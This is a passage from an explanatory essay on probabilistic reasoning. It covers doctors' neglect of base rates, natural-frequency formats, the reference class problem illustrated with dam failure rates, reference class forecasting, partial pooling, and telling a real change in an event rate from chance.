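| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

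All twelve medians are too high. The breast cancer case was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms and no particular risk factors. The practitioners' estimate of 5% is about twenty times the true figure.

An estimate of 50% after a positive mammogram could come from a wrong starting point, from giving the mammogram too much weight, or from both. To separate these, Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds after the test by the same practitioner's odds before it. The result is an imputed likelihood ratio, the weight that the practitioner in effect gave to the test result. The median for a positive mammogram was 44.3, higher than the 13 to 33 supported by research. The practitioners therefore overrated the mammogram, but almost all of their error came from the base rate. Someone who starts from their 5% and applies the correct ratio arrives at between 41% and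 63%, while someone who starts from the correct 0.2–0.3% and applies their inflated ratio arrives at between 8% and 12%, which is nearly right.

With the stress test, most of the error came from how practitioners updated their estimates. Their median ratio for a positive result was 21, but the research supports only 2.0 to 2.7. The correct ratio would have raised their starting estimate of 10% to about 20%, but they said 70%. By contrast, they underweighted negative mammograms. A negative result should cut the odds of cancer to between a twentieth and a quarter of what they were, but the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical practitioner didn't lower the odds.

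For the urine culture, the practitioners' ratio of 9.0 matched the research exactly, and their error was in the starting estimate. Morgan and colleagues warn that such matches may be an artefact, because people who start with a high estimate have little room to raise it.

The same practitioners also answered the one-in-a-thousand problem, this time with the test's detection rate stated. Their median answer was 95%. The question gave the base rate, so ignorance of it cannot explain this answer. A positive result would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to raise the probability from 0.1% to 95%, but the true ratio is 20. The practitioners therefore assumed the wrong base rate in realistic cases and also disregarded the right one when they had it.

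These numbers matter for patients if doctors act on them. After a positive stress test, 78% of the practitioners would have treated the patient for ischaemia, though the chance that it was present was at most 11%. After a clear chest X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics. But the practitioners may not think in probabilities when they decide. One told the researchers that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine". Many also worked in teaching hospitals, where serious disease is more common than in the general population, and this may have raised their estimates.

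*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests instead that the practitioners' probability estimates also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor may report a number higher than the chance of disease to reflect how seriously to take the possibility. This would explain why all the errors in the table are in the same direction. It is less convincing for the textbook problem, which doesn't name the disease or state any consequences. That problem still drew the same answer, 95%, that many of Casscells's physicians gave forty years earlier.

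If doctors misjudge probabilities largely because they don't know the base rate, showing them the count should help. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* reports on 25 intensive care doctors who estimated how common a fungal pneumonia is among patients with weakened immunity and failing lungs. Their median estimate was 16 percentage points too high, and the five specialists in the disease also overestimated it. After seeing the counted results, the doctors were 2 points too high. Their estimates of the chance of disease given a PCR test went from 22 points too high to 3 points too low. Because they had just seen the answers, this shows that doctors will accept a count when they have one, but not how long they remember it.

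### Other doctors, similar errors

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The median estimate for breast cancer was 10% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one, and the median answer to the textbook problem was again 95%. For cervical cancer, the physicians estimated 5% before any test, 500 times the 0.01% that the evidence gave. Their estimates were closest for COVID-19, at 80% before a test, where the evidence gave 45–56%, and 99% after a positive one, where it gave 95%. Ataç and colleagues credit the health ministry's up-to-date guidance for this. Part of the explanation must be simpler, since a probability of 50% can be overestimated by at most a factor of two, and large proportional errors are possible only for rare conditions.

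Surgeons did somewhat better in a study with a different design. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave 142 surgeons up to eight cases, each with four possible answers ranked by how closely they followed Bayes' theorem. In one case, the surgeon has estimated a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A CT scan that detects 85% of such fractures, and correctly clears 75% of unbroken wrists, then shows a possible fracture. The likelihood ratio is 3.4, so the chance rises to about 15%. Only 11% of the surgeons chose this figure, while 35% chose to rely on the scan more than on their own estimate. The other 54% agreed that the scan makes a fracture more probable without making it certain. That would be equally true if the initial estimate were 60%, so their answer doesn't show whether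 they took the 5% into account. The results are therefore evidence of neglect of the prior for only about a third of the surgeons.

People can neglect a high prior as well as a low one. In another of the cases, a surgeon is 99% sure that a bone has died, and then a test that is 95% accurate comes back negative. The chance that the bone is dead is still about 84%, but only 28% of the surgeons chose "high probability". In both cases the prior was the surgeon's own judgment rather than a measured frequency, so those who deferred to the test were setting aside their own opinion.

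It is unclear whether experience helps. In Parisien and colleagues' study, years in practice made no difference. Hefter and colleagues compared 30 physicians with 56 students on eight test problems and scored them by correctness and confidence. The physicians did not do significantly better, and both groups had negative average scores, which means confidence in wrong answers outweighed confidence in right ones. Specialists and senior physicians did better than doctors in training, but the groups were small, with 19 people in one and 11 in the other.

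### Whether the trouble is the mind or the format

Psychologists agree that people do badly on these problems but disagree about why. Kahneman and Tversky blamed a flaw in human reasoning and concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all". Their work reversed the earlier view that people are too conservative, meaning that they change their beliefs too little in response to new evidence. The first experiments, by Ward Edwards, had found this, according to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject. The two findings are compatible. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022), previous research suggests that people tend to give too little weight to both the prior and the new evidence, by amounts that vary with the person and the situation.

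Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested in the laboratory whether feedback corrects base-rate neglect. Most people in their main group neglected the base rate at first. A control group did a version of the task that ruled out this mistake but offered a similar chance to learn from feedback. The main group learned slowly, and after 200 rounds of feedback it had only partly corrected its beliefs. This suggests that people who start with a wrong picture of the problem interpret the feedback through it.

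People can also use the base rate out of habit, without thinking. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* describes experiments that included problems where the base rate was not a valid guide. People used it anyway in 26% of their answers, and those who relied on it most in the ordinary problems were the most likely to misuse it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blames people's errors with base rates on how experimenters present the numbers. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* he recalls driving to an HIV test and wondering what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test detected 99% of infections but also gave a positive result for 0.5% of uninfected men. He could not work through Bayes' theorem while driving, so he pictured 10,000 men. Two would have the virus and almost certainly test positive, and about 50 of the others would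 also test positive. A man who tested positive would therefore have about a 4% chance (2 in 52) of being infected.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, meaning whole numbers that come from dividing a single sample into groups. They make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate. If a sick people and b healthy people test positive, the probability that someone who tests positive is sick is a/(a + b). Gigerenzer compares the mind to a pocket calculator designed for decimal numbers, which gives wrong answers when someone enters binary numbers even though it can multiply. He argues that people met events one at a time for most of human history and that percentages are a recent invention, so an evolved ability to reason about evidence would work on counts.

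Early on, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved about half of the problems they were given in natural frequencies, but only 16% of the same problems in percentages. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the Casscells problem in counts, and 72% of their subjects solved it. Comparing this with the physicians' 18% overstates the benefit of the format, because the new version changed more than the numbers. The wording in Johnson and Tubau shows that it also stated that the test detects every case and that a lottery had chosen the people tested.

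According to the nested-sets account, whose main statement is Barbey and Sloman (2007), counts help because they show how the groups are related. To solve the problem, people have to see that sick people with positive results are a subset of everyone with positive results. Percentages hide this, because 100% of the sick and 5% of the healthy are shares of two different groups. If this account is right, anything that makes the subsets visible should help, and the explanation doesn't require a special ability to handle counts.

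Diagrams are a good test of the two theories. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. On average, 4% of people solve problems that use percentages. Natural frequencies raise this to 24%, adding a diagram to the percentages raises it to 26%, and using both natural frequencies and a diagram raises it to 47%. A picture of the subsets therefore helps about as much as counts do. In another experiment in the review, students learned from diagrams with wording about either chances or frequencies, and the two groups improved equally.

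These results favour the nested-sets account, but the two sides disagree less than their debate suggests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the subset structure had always been part of what they meant by natural frequencies. As Johnson and Tubau point out, both sides accept that other kinds of counts hardly help. For example, "80 of 100 sick people and 10 of 100 healthy people" helps no more than percentages do, because the two groups of 100 do not reflect how common the disease is. The remaining dispute is over the evolutionary explanation, and the nested-sets account predicts much the same results without it.

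Neither theory explains why three quarters of people fail even with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 German university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their calculations. Given a problem in counts, 49% converted the counts to probabilities, as they had learned at school. Only 9% of these students got it right, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Given a problem in probabilities, few students converted them to counts, but 53% of those who did got it right. The students chose their own method, so those who used counts might have been better at mathematics, but the strongest group of mathematics students did not choose counts more often than the rest.

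### What training adds

Fenwick and colleagues argue that research has spent too long comparing formats and too little on how people learn to solve these problems. Their best evidence comes from training, as in an experiment where Gigerenzer and Peter Sedlmeier taught some people to put numbers into Bayes' theorem and others to redraw the problem in counts. Almost nobody could solve such problems beforehand. Afterwards about 60% of the formula group could, and 75–90% of the counts group. Five weeks later the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the counts group had kept its gains. But when the experimenters paid people for remembering, the formula group stayed at about 70%, and some of its members said they had practised.

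The advantage of counts is also smaller among people with relevant background knowledge. In a Korean study, about 86% of medical students solved the problems after either kind of training, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better using the formula. In another study, advanced medical students solved 73% of problems using tree diagrams with probabilities and 80% using the same diagrams with counts. These results suggest that the format matters most to beginners, because counts leave them less to calculate.

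Woike and colleagues sorted more than 10,000 answers to Bayesian reasoning problems by the rule that would have produced them. Bayes' theorem and five simpler rules, including repeating the base rate and subtracting the false-positive rate from 100%, accounted for about 64% of the answers. People get these problems wrong in different ways, and some use only the base rate.

Explaining why false positives occur can also help. In one experiment, telling people that harmless cysts can cause a positive mammogram raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 42%. In later studies, though, such explanations sometimes made errors smaller without producing correct answers.

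The claim about expertise is the least well supported part of the review. Fenwick and colleagues expect mathematically trained people to do well in any format, but they base this partly on their own unpublished work, and they present their theory as a research programme. The studies of doctors suggest that if expertise helps, it has to be expertise in probability, since years of medical practice often don't make people better at judging probabilities.

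The practical advice is less controversial. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* notes that natural frequencies are now the recommended way for doctors to explain risks to patients. A patient who hears "one of the 51 people with this result has the disease" doesn't have to calculate the risk.

### When ignoring a base rate is reasonable

All these experiments assume that the base rate is known and that it applies. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had been "oversold" on the fallacy. He read the evidence as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, especially when they have learned them from experience or when the base rates are reliable. Few tasks fit Bayes' theorem neatly, and he thought it wrong to apply the theorem without checking its assumptions or asking what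 people were trying to achieve. He also objected that studies ignored how ambiguous, unreliable or unstable base rates often are in real life, where a person who gives one little weight may be right to distrust it. And where the details of a case already carry the same information, a person could ignore the base rate "with impunity".

The Chicago study supports Koehler's reading of the evidence. For 21 of 27 diagnoses, doctors who believed a disease was more common tended to rate it as more likely in the patients described to them. The effect was small, and Rottman and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors gave their beliefs enough weight, but the doctors were using base rates, including inaccurate ones.

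Distrusting a base rate can be rational. In *Seeing is believing*, Welsh and Navarro (2012) designed experiments in which neglecting the base rate was often the right strategy, and found that people relied on a base rate more when they trusted the data behind it. A count from ten years ago, or from another country, deserves less weight than one from last month's patients.

Koehler's critics accepted much of his critique. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) called it persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), the philosopher Isaac Levi objected that Koehler had blurred the difference between *requiring* people to set their probability equal to a base rate and *permitting* them to. Someone who departs from a base rate she was only permitted to adopt has made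 no mistake.

Uncertainty about base rates might excuse some of the doctors' disagreement over the prevalence of pneumonia among coughing patients, which varies with the season and the clinic. It does little to excuse their breast cancer estimate. The survey described a woman of a stated age with no symptoms or risk factors, and uncertainty about her base rate could hardly explain the gap between 0.3% and 5%. It also doesn't excuse errors on the textbook problem, which gave the base rate.

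Gigerenzer added that the experimenters neglected base rates themselves, because they decided whether their subjects reasoned like Bayesians by using significance tests, which ignore the prior probability of the hypothesis. Whether such tests commit the base-rate fallacy is disputed. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that they do. Frequentists answer, as Spanos (2010) explains, that a hypothesis has no probability in their theory, so it has no base rate to neglect. Dethier finds that Howson misunderstood the frequentist theory, but doubts that the positive case for it would persuade anyone not already sympathetic.

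On the way to Frankfurt, Gigerenzer had also thought of the difficulty that Koehler described. The 0.02% infection rate was for German men in general, and he belonged to several other groups with different rates. If he had used a group with a tenth of that rate, a positive test would have meant a 0.4% chance of infection instead of 4%.

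## Choosing which past cases to count

Gigerenzer could not use Bayes' theorem to decide which group of men to count himself in, because he had to choose a group to get the base rate the theorem requires. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Every case belongs to many classes, often with different base rates, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

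The English logician John Venn raised the problem in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both could be true. Venn asked whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in 1935. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, quotes his advice to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. When two classes overlap, as Venn's do, Reichenbach would count only the people who belong to both. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach thought no inference was possible until somebody had counted them.

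In rare cases, the counts for two classes are enough to determine the answer for someone who belongs to both. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a variant of a puzzle from the 1970s. A thousand people attended a rodeo, and only ten of them paid. Ten are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is counted as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. But he must have paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. Roth and Tolbert treat the case as needing data on Canadian Scouts, which these counts make unnecessary.

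### Why Bayesians have the problem too

Frequentists plainly have a reference class problem, since they define probability by a class of trials. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other schools have it as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of probability should guide people's reasoning and decisions about particular cases.
2. To do so, it has to tie the probability of an event to something besides the opinions of the person judging it, such as observed frequencies, the evidence, or the physical set-up that produces the event.
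3. Each of these ties depends on how one describes the case, and every case fits many descriptions.
4. Different descriptions give different probabilities, and the theories provide no way of picking out the correct one.

Any theory of probability informative enough to be useful has the problem of choosing which cases to count. On the propensity view, for example, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A dam's tendency to fail then depends on whether we define the set-up as any rockfill dam, this dam with its present spillway, or this dam with next spring's snowmelt. If the set-up includes every physical detail, it exists only once and nobody can measure its tendency.

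The strongest reply comes from Bayesians who deny that probability needs any such tie. A person who takes account of everything she knows has one probability for the dam, and she never has to choose a class. This is right, but it gives her very little guidance on what that probability should be. Williamson imagines a sample in which 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and asks how confident we should be that Cheesewright, who is 21, will develop one. A strict subjective Bayesian may give any answer. Hájek calls such positions "no-theory theories". A Bayesian who wants the answer to be near 17% has to require that beliefs match frequencies, and then has to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection in medicine. Even if a patient's probability is a degree of belief, the doctor still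 has to decide which objective considerations should bear on it.

Williamson shows that combining Reichenbach's rule with Bayesian conditioning also leads to a contradiction. Suppose 17% of all 21-year-olds get a cough, as do 97% of those with tuberculosis. Under the rule, the probability that Cheesewright gets a cough is 17% if we know only his age, 97% if we learn that he has tuberculosis, and apparently still 17% if we learn that he does not. But the probability before learning must be a weighted average of the two possible probabilities afterwards, and an average of 97% and 17% equals 17% only if there is no chance that he has tuberculosis. The easiest figure to give up is the 17% for Cheesewright without tuberculosis. Since people with the disease get coughs far more often than average, people without it must get them less often than average. How much less depends on how many 21-year-olds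 have tuberculosis, which the example doesn't specify.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. A dam then has one probability of failing given that it is made of rockfill and another given that it is new, but no unconditional probability of failing. He thinks this dissolves the metaphysical problem of what the probability really is. He concedes that it leaves the epistemological problem of which number the dam's owner should act on.

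### The yearly chance that one dam fails

The example here is an American rockfill dam, 70 metres (230 feet) high, whose reservoir first filled two years ago. Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, divided the number of recorded failures by the number of dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam standing for one year. Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman, in *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, did the same for dams at least 40 feet high built since 1900. The ranges in the table are calculated from the counts alone, using the square-root rule that Love applied to earthquakes and magnetic storms.

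| Reference class | Failures | Dam-years | Yearly chance of failure | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dams | 2,694 | 5,628,516 | 0.048% | 0.046–0.050% |
| Rockfill dams | 111 | 77,274 | 0.144% | 0.118–0.172% |
| Dams in their first five years | 829 | 452,584 | 0.183% | 0.171–0.196% |
| Dams at least 40 feet high | 139 | 512,745 | 0.027% | 0.023–0.032% |
| Dams 300 to 400 feet high | 1 | 4,708 | 0.021% | 0–0.085% |

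The dam belongs to all of the first four classes, and the highest of their rates is almost seven times the lowest. Among these four, only the ranges for rockfill dams and new dams overlap, and only slightly, so more data on the same classes would do little to bring the rates together.

Part of the gap comes from what counts as a failure. Dupuis and colleagues gave every recorded failure equal weight, however small the dam. Stanford University's dam-safety programme, the NPDP, lists 1,645 American failures between 1848 and 2017, and 1,546 of those dams were less than 15 metres high, so the rate for all dams is mostly a rate for small ones. Dupuis and colleagues also added 6% to the count for old failures that probably went unrecorded, and they regard their rates as rough orders of magnitude. Their rate for dams finished since 1990 is 0.144%, seven times the rate for dams of the 1950s and 1960s.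 They attribute this mainly to better reporting, which can raise the recorded rate without the dams getting worse.

A narrower class usually fits the case better but contains fewer cases. In a comparison that used 96 of their 139 failures, Ferrante and colleagues counted four among dams at least 200 feet high, a yearly rate of 0.019%. Raising the threshold to 250 feet left one failure and cut the rate to 0.008%. One more failure would have doubled that rate. The researchers warn that dividing the record by many attributes at once can produce artificially low estimates, because most of the small groups will happen to contain no failures. The dam itself is the class that fits perfectly, but its record is only two years without a failure, so the 95% upper bound on its yearly chance of failure is 78%.

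### The outside view

In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo used a story from Kahneman's career to distinguish two ways of forecasting. In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He asked the members to write down how long the project would take, and all the estimates fell between 18 and 30 months. He then asked one member, a curriculum expert, about other teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

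The first estimates took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The expert's recollection gave the outside view, a forecast from the results of similar past cases. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, although he already knew how other teams had fared, which is an example of base-rate neglect. This is only an anecdote, though, and the reference class was unusually easy to choose, since nobody on the team disputed that other curriculum projects were the right comparison.

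Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and uses it to raise the estimate for the new project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found that nearly nine in ten of 258 large transport projects cost more than their planners forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. In 2004 the British government began to recommend increases based on such data. It advised planners of rail projects to add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

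The first project to use the uplifts was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies, about £320 million in all. Based on the reference class, the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh later built a single shorter line, which cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The two plans differ too much for this to be a fair test of the forecast, but the overrun shows that a correct uplift does not stop a project from going badly.

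Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method more directly, on the records of finished projects. It predicted both cost and duration better than the standard techniques that work from a project's own details. The main criticism is that overruns look much larger when measured from an early estimate than from the signed contract price, so the class of "projects that overran" depends partly on which estimate the researcher picks. All of this evidence is also about overruns, which are common enough that hundreds of finished projects show how large they tend to be. It gives little reason to expect the same success with events that have happened once or never, where the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class.

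In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people now use "outside view" to mean extrapolating a trend, arguing from a single analogy, deferring to experts, averaging many opinions, or distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. Some of these may be good habits, but each needs its own evidence. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method used. This seems right, because otherwise a person who relies on one loose analogy can appear to be backed by the evidence from Flyvbjerg's 258 projects.

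### Narrow classes, merged classes and averages

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves Reichenbach's rule under certain assumptions. If forecasters can sort cases into groups but cannot tell the members of a group apart, they must give every member the same probability, and they do best by giving each group its own frequency. This holds under every proper scoring rule, meaning any score that is best in expectation when forecasters state what they believe. But the proof assumes that they know the exact frequency in each group, and for dams 300 to 400 feet high they know only that one has failed in 4,708 dam-years. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, addresses this conflict between a precise rate for a broad class and a vague rate for a narrow one, and finds that some earlier solutions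 give unreasonable probabilities.

Reichenbach would want the rate for rockfill dams in their first five years. If nobody had counted it, one could try to estimate it from the two broader rates, 0.144% and 0.183%. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude only that it lies between them. A simple average gives 0.16%. Both answers are probably too low, since rockfill dams and young dams are each riskier than the average dam, and a dam that is both should be riskier than a dam that is only one.

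Thorn's formula for merging two rates, r₁ and r₂, is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

The formula gives sensible results for rates near 50%. If 60% of the people in a building's south-facing flats own cars, and 70% of the people on its third floor do, it gives a 78% chance that someone in both groups owns one. For the dam it gives one failure in about 380,000 years, which would make a new rockfill dam about 180 times as safe as the average dam. This happens because 50% is the formula's neutral point, so any lower rate counts as evidence against failure, even a rate three times the normal one.

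The philosopher John Pollock's formula avoids this by including the overall rate. Pollock took that rate from the set of all objects, and Thorn rightly objects that this leads to peculiar answers. If we use the set of all dams instead, the formula amounts to multiplying the average dam's odds of failure by 3.0 because this dam is rockfill and by 3.8 because it is young. The result is 0.55% a year, assuming the two effects are independent.

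Dupuis and colleagues fitted formulas to type and age together. Their results for a new rockfill dam are 0.42%, or 0.78% with the period of construction included. These figures also deserve some caution, because the fit gave every subgroup equal weight, however many failures it held. The simpler formula puts new earthfill dams at 0.05%, which cannot be right, because most dams are earthfill and the counted rate for all new dams is 0.183%. Still, all three estimates for the new rockfill dam are several times the average of the two broader rates.

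Averaging works better when the classes give competing estimates of the same quantity. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could count North Korean men, members of his family, or dictators of small countries. Each class has different faults, so some of their errors cancel in an average. The dam's type and age are separate causes of risk, so averaging their failure rates ignores the fact that the dam has both.

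### Partial pooling

Analysts also need not choose between a small class and a large one. In partial pooling, they move the rate for each small class toward the overall rate, and move it further the less data the class has:

pooled rate = (k + m × W) / (τ + W)

Here k is the number of failures in the class, τ is the class's total dam-years, and m is the overall failure rate. W is the weight given to the overall rate, in imaginary dam-years. Winkler and colleagues did the same calculation for the contrast agent, with the old drug in place of the other dams.

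The analyst can estimate W by comparing the spread among the classes' rates with the spread that chance alone would produce. For Ferrante and colleagues' five height classes, a standard method gives a W of about 20,000 dam-years. With this W and the overall rate of 2.71 failures per 10,000 dam-years, the pooled rates are as follows.

| Height in feet | Failures | Dam-years | Own rate per 10,000 | Pooled rate per 10,000 | Weight on own rate |
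|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–100 | 104 | 431,276 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 96% |
| 100–200 | 25 | 59,851 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 75% |
| 200–300 | 8 | 13,721 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 41% |
| 300–400 | 1 | 4,708 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 400–800 | 1 | 3,189 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 14% |

Pooling hardly changes the rate for the lowest dams, which have plenty of data. The rate for the 200–300 class, which includes the 70-metre dam, falls by about a third. Ferrante and colleagues saw a similar effect with a prior based partly on expert judgment, which lowered the estimate for the tallest dams from 4.7 to 3.2 per 10,000 and the upper end of the 90% range from 12 to 7.7.

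Partial pooling is probably the best of these remedies when there are several related classes with some events in each. Someone still has to decide which dams belong in the pool, though, and five classes are too few to estimate W precisely. If the tallest dams are safer because engineers inspect them more often, as Ferrante and colleagues expect, pooling makes the difference look smaller than it is.

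### Using disagreement to correct a model

Insurers and hospitals make thousands of predictions with the same model, and this gives them a way to settle disagreements. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both models match the observed rates in every class that anyone has checked, yet they often give the same patient very different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure, which they developed with Scott Weinstein, for correcting them:

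1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and collect the patients on whom the models differ by more than that.
2. Separate the patients to whom model A gives the higher probability from those to whom model B does, and keep the larger group.
3. Count how many of this group actually returned. The models' average predictions for the group differ by more than 5 points, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 2.5.
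4. Shift that model's predictions for the group to match the count, and start again.

Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes, by at least a certain amount. The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. When they do, the models differ by more than 5 points on at most 5% of patients. Roth and Tolbert calculate that this takes around 800 rounds and 34,000 patients, leaving out constant factors, if both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less. The patients on whom the models disagree form the reference class for testing them, so nobody has to think of one beforehand.

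This does not help with a single dam, as Roth and Tolbert accept, because there is no group of similar disagreements to count. The dam could fail or survive next year whether its chance of failure was 0.03% or 0.3%. Rare events are difficult for the method even when there are many of them, because a tolerance of 5 percentage points is a hundred times the average dam's yearly chance of failure. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, their formula requires about two billion dam-years, nearly 400 times the whole American record.

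### When each side picks its own class

At a public hearing, the dam's owner could cite the rate for large dams, 0.027%, while residents downstream cite the rate for new dams, 0.183%. Both figures are accurate. Similarly, in disputes over forecasts about AI, each side can find a class of past technologies that supports its view.

Forecasters can start by checking what each class leaves out. The owner's class leaves out the dam's age, and the residents' class leaves out its size. If new dams of every size are 3.8 times as likely to fail as the average dam of that size, a new large dam has about a 0.10% chance of failing, and the multiplier for rockfill raises that to about 0.31%. The two sides can then argue about whether the multipliers apply to this dam, which engineers can investigate.

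A 2020 dispute on the forecasting site Metaculus involved a similar omission. The question was whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the yearly death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3%, and argued that the evidence could not justify raising it to 10%, which would take a likelihood ratio of about 37. Another forecaster answered that most of the risk did not come from natural death, so the actuarial table was the wrong place to start.

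A lawyer can likewise challenge the class an expert witness used. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that choosing a class takes judgment, but argues that formal analysis is still possible in court. Choosing the class before looking at its rate makes it harder to pick a convenient one. Forecasters can also test a rule for choosing classes, such as "use the narrowest class with at least twenty events", by applying it to many past questions and scoring the results. This can test the rule against hundreds of outcomes, whereas the dam provides only one.

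If people still disagree about which past cases to count, the disagreement may not matter to the decision. If a new spillway is worth its cost at a yearly risk of 0.03%, it is also worth it at 0.3%, so the owner can build it without settling which reference class is right.

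## Telling a change in the rate from chance

The dam's owner and the residents downstream disagree about which failures to count, but both assume that dams will keep failing as often as they have. Anyone who applies a past base rate to next year is forecasting that the rate will not change. The estimates of nuclear use depended on the same forecast, since they treated every year since 1945 as equally dangerous.

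A stationary process has a constant underlying rate, while a trend is a lasting change in the rate or level. People can observe only the events, not the underlying rate. Even a stationary process produces some decades with many events and others with none, purely by chance. After a long quiet spell, the rate may have fallen, or the quiet may be due to chance.

### Thirty quiet years

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has happened once a decade on average, and thirty years then pass without one. If the disasters follow a Poisson process and the rate has not changed, the chance of thirty years without a disaster is e^(−3), or 5.0%. If the rate has halved, to one disaster every twenty years, the chance is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

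A conventional significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change if results at least as extreme as those observed would occur no more than 5% of the time at an unchanged rate. Thirty years without a disaster just meet that standard. Thirty years with one disaster would not, because an unchanged rate produces one or none 20% of the time. So if the rate has halved, the test detects it only in the 22% of cases where no disaster occurs. In the other 78%, the analyst reports no significant change, and readers may take this as evidence that nothing changed. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the halving, the analyst would need around 200 years of data from after it happened.

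The likelihood ratio makes better use of the same thirty years. The record of those years is 4.5 times as probable if the rate has halved as if it has stayed the same. Someone who had put the probability of a halving at 10% should therefore raise it to 33%, and someone who started at 50% should raise it to 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

| Quiet years | Chance if the rate is unchanged | Chance if it has halved | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes | A 50% prior becomes |
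|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 | 15% | 62% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 8% | 12.2 | 58% | 92% |

After thirty years, the sceptic and the even-handed observer still disagree about how likely it is that the rate has halved, but their forecasts are closer together than those beliefs. Averaging over the two possible rates, the sceptic should put the probability of a disaster in the next decade at 55%, and the even-handed observer should put it at 44%. Someone certain that the rate had not changed would put it at 63%.

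Quiet years are stronger evidence for a large fall in the rate than for a small one. If the rate had dropped to a tenth of its old value, the likelihood ratio would be 15. The ratio cannot exceed 20, because the quiet years had a 5% probability at the old rate and would have a 100% probability if the disaster had become impossible. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the danger had vanished should raise that to only 17% after thirty quiet years.

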